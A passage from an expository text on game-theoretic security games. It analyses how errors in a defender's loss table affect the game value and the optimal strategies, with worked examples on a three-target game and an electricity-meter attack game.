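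The strategy calculated from $B$ is also nearly optimal. It keeps the loss in $B$ to at most $V(B)$, so it keeps the true loss to at most $V(B) + \varepsilon$, which is at most $V(A) + 2\varepsilon$. Its probabilities may still be far from the optimal ones. If the defender has two rows whose losses are all equal, a tiny error can make either row look like the only right choice, but choosing that row barely increases the loss.

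For small errors, we can say more. If both players' optimal strategies are unique, then

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial a_{ij}} = y_i w_j .$$

To prove this, add a small positive amount $t$ to $a_{ij}$. Let $V_t$ be the new value and $y^t$ and $w^t$ optimal strategies for the new table. If the defender keeps the old strategy $y$ against $w^t$, the expected loss in the new table is at least $V_t$, because $w^t$ is optimal there. In the old table it is at most $V$, because $y$ is optimal there. The two losses differ by $t\,y_iw^t_j$, so $V_t - V \le t\,y_iw^t_j$. Pairing $y^t$ with the old $w$ in the same way gives a lower bound, and therefore

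$$y^t_i\,w_j \;\le\; \frac{V_t - V}{t} \;\le\; y_i\,w^t_j .$$

As $t$ shrinks to zero, the new strategies approach optimal strategies of the old table. Since those are unique, both bounds approach $y_iw_j$. For negative $t$, the inequalities reverse, and the limit is the same.

When the defender has more than one optimal strategy, raising and lowering a loss can affect the game's value differently. Suppose the attacker has one action and the defender has two, each with a loss of 1. Raising one loss does not change the value, because the defender uses the other action, but lowering it reduces the value by the same amount.

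In the three-target game, the optimal strategies are unique, and the derivatives are

| | Strike 1 | Strike 2 | Strike 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect 1 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Protect 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Protect 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The derivatives of the value with respect to the entries sum to one, because adding the same amount to every entry raises the value by that amount. At row 2, column 1, where the loss is 5, the value rises at a rate of 0.16 per unit of additional loss. This rate changes as the loss grows, so increasing the loss from 5 to 6 raises the value by slightly less than 0.16, from 1.4 to $\tfrac{17}{11}$, or about 1.55. The derivative is largest for the loss of 3 from an unprotected strike on target 2, so an accurate estimate of that loss would be more useful than an accurate estimate of the larger loss at target 1.

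These rates apply only if the defender adapts to the new table. A defender who still believes that the loss is 5 protects target 1 with probability 0.6 and has an expected loss of 1.8 if the attacker strikes there. This loss is 0.25 higher than the best possible guarantee and 0.4 higher than the defender expects. The zeros in the table also hold only while target 3 is not worth striking.

In the electricity game, many entries depend on the same underlying quantity, so we add their derivatives. The value depends most on how far meter 4 can shift the estimate by itself, at a rate of about 0.23. That shift is the smallest non-zero number in the table, but it applies whenever the attacker chooses meters 1 and 4 and the defender has secured meter 1. The strategies are more sensitive to small changes in the entries than the value is. The defender never secures meters 1 and 4 together, but doing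 so would raise the expected shift by only about 0.015 MW. If the shift from meters 5 and 10 together were 4.79 MW instead of 4.84, securing meters 1 and 4 together would be worthwhile too.

A defender who knows only a range for each loss can enter the highest value in each range. The true expected loss is then at most the calculated one, whatever the attacker does, so the guarantee holds for every table within the ranges. No other strategy has a better guarantee over all these tables, because the table of highest losses is one of them. For example, if the loss from an unprotected strike on target 1 may be anything from 4 to 6, the defender should use 6 and protect target 1 with probability $\tfrac7{11}$, which guarantees an expected loss of at most $\tfrac{17}{11}$.
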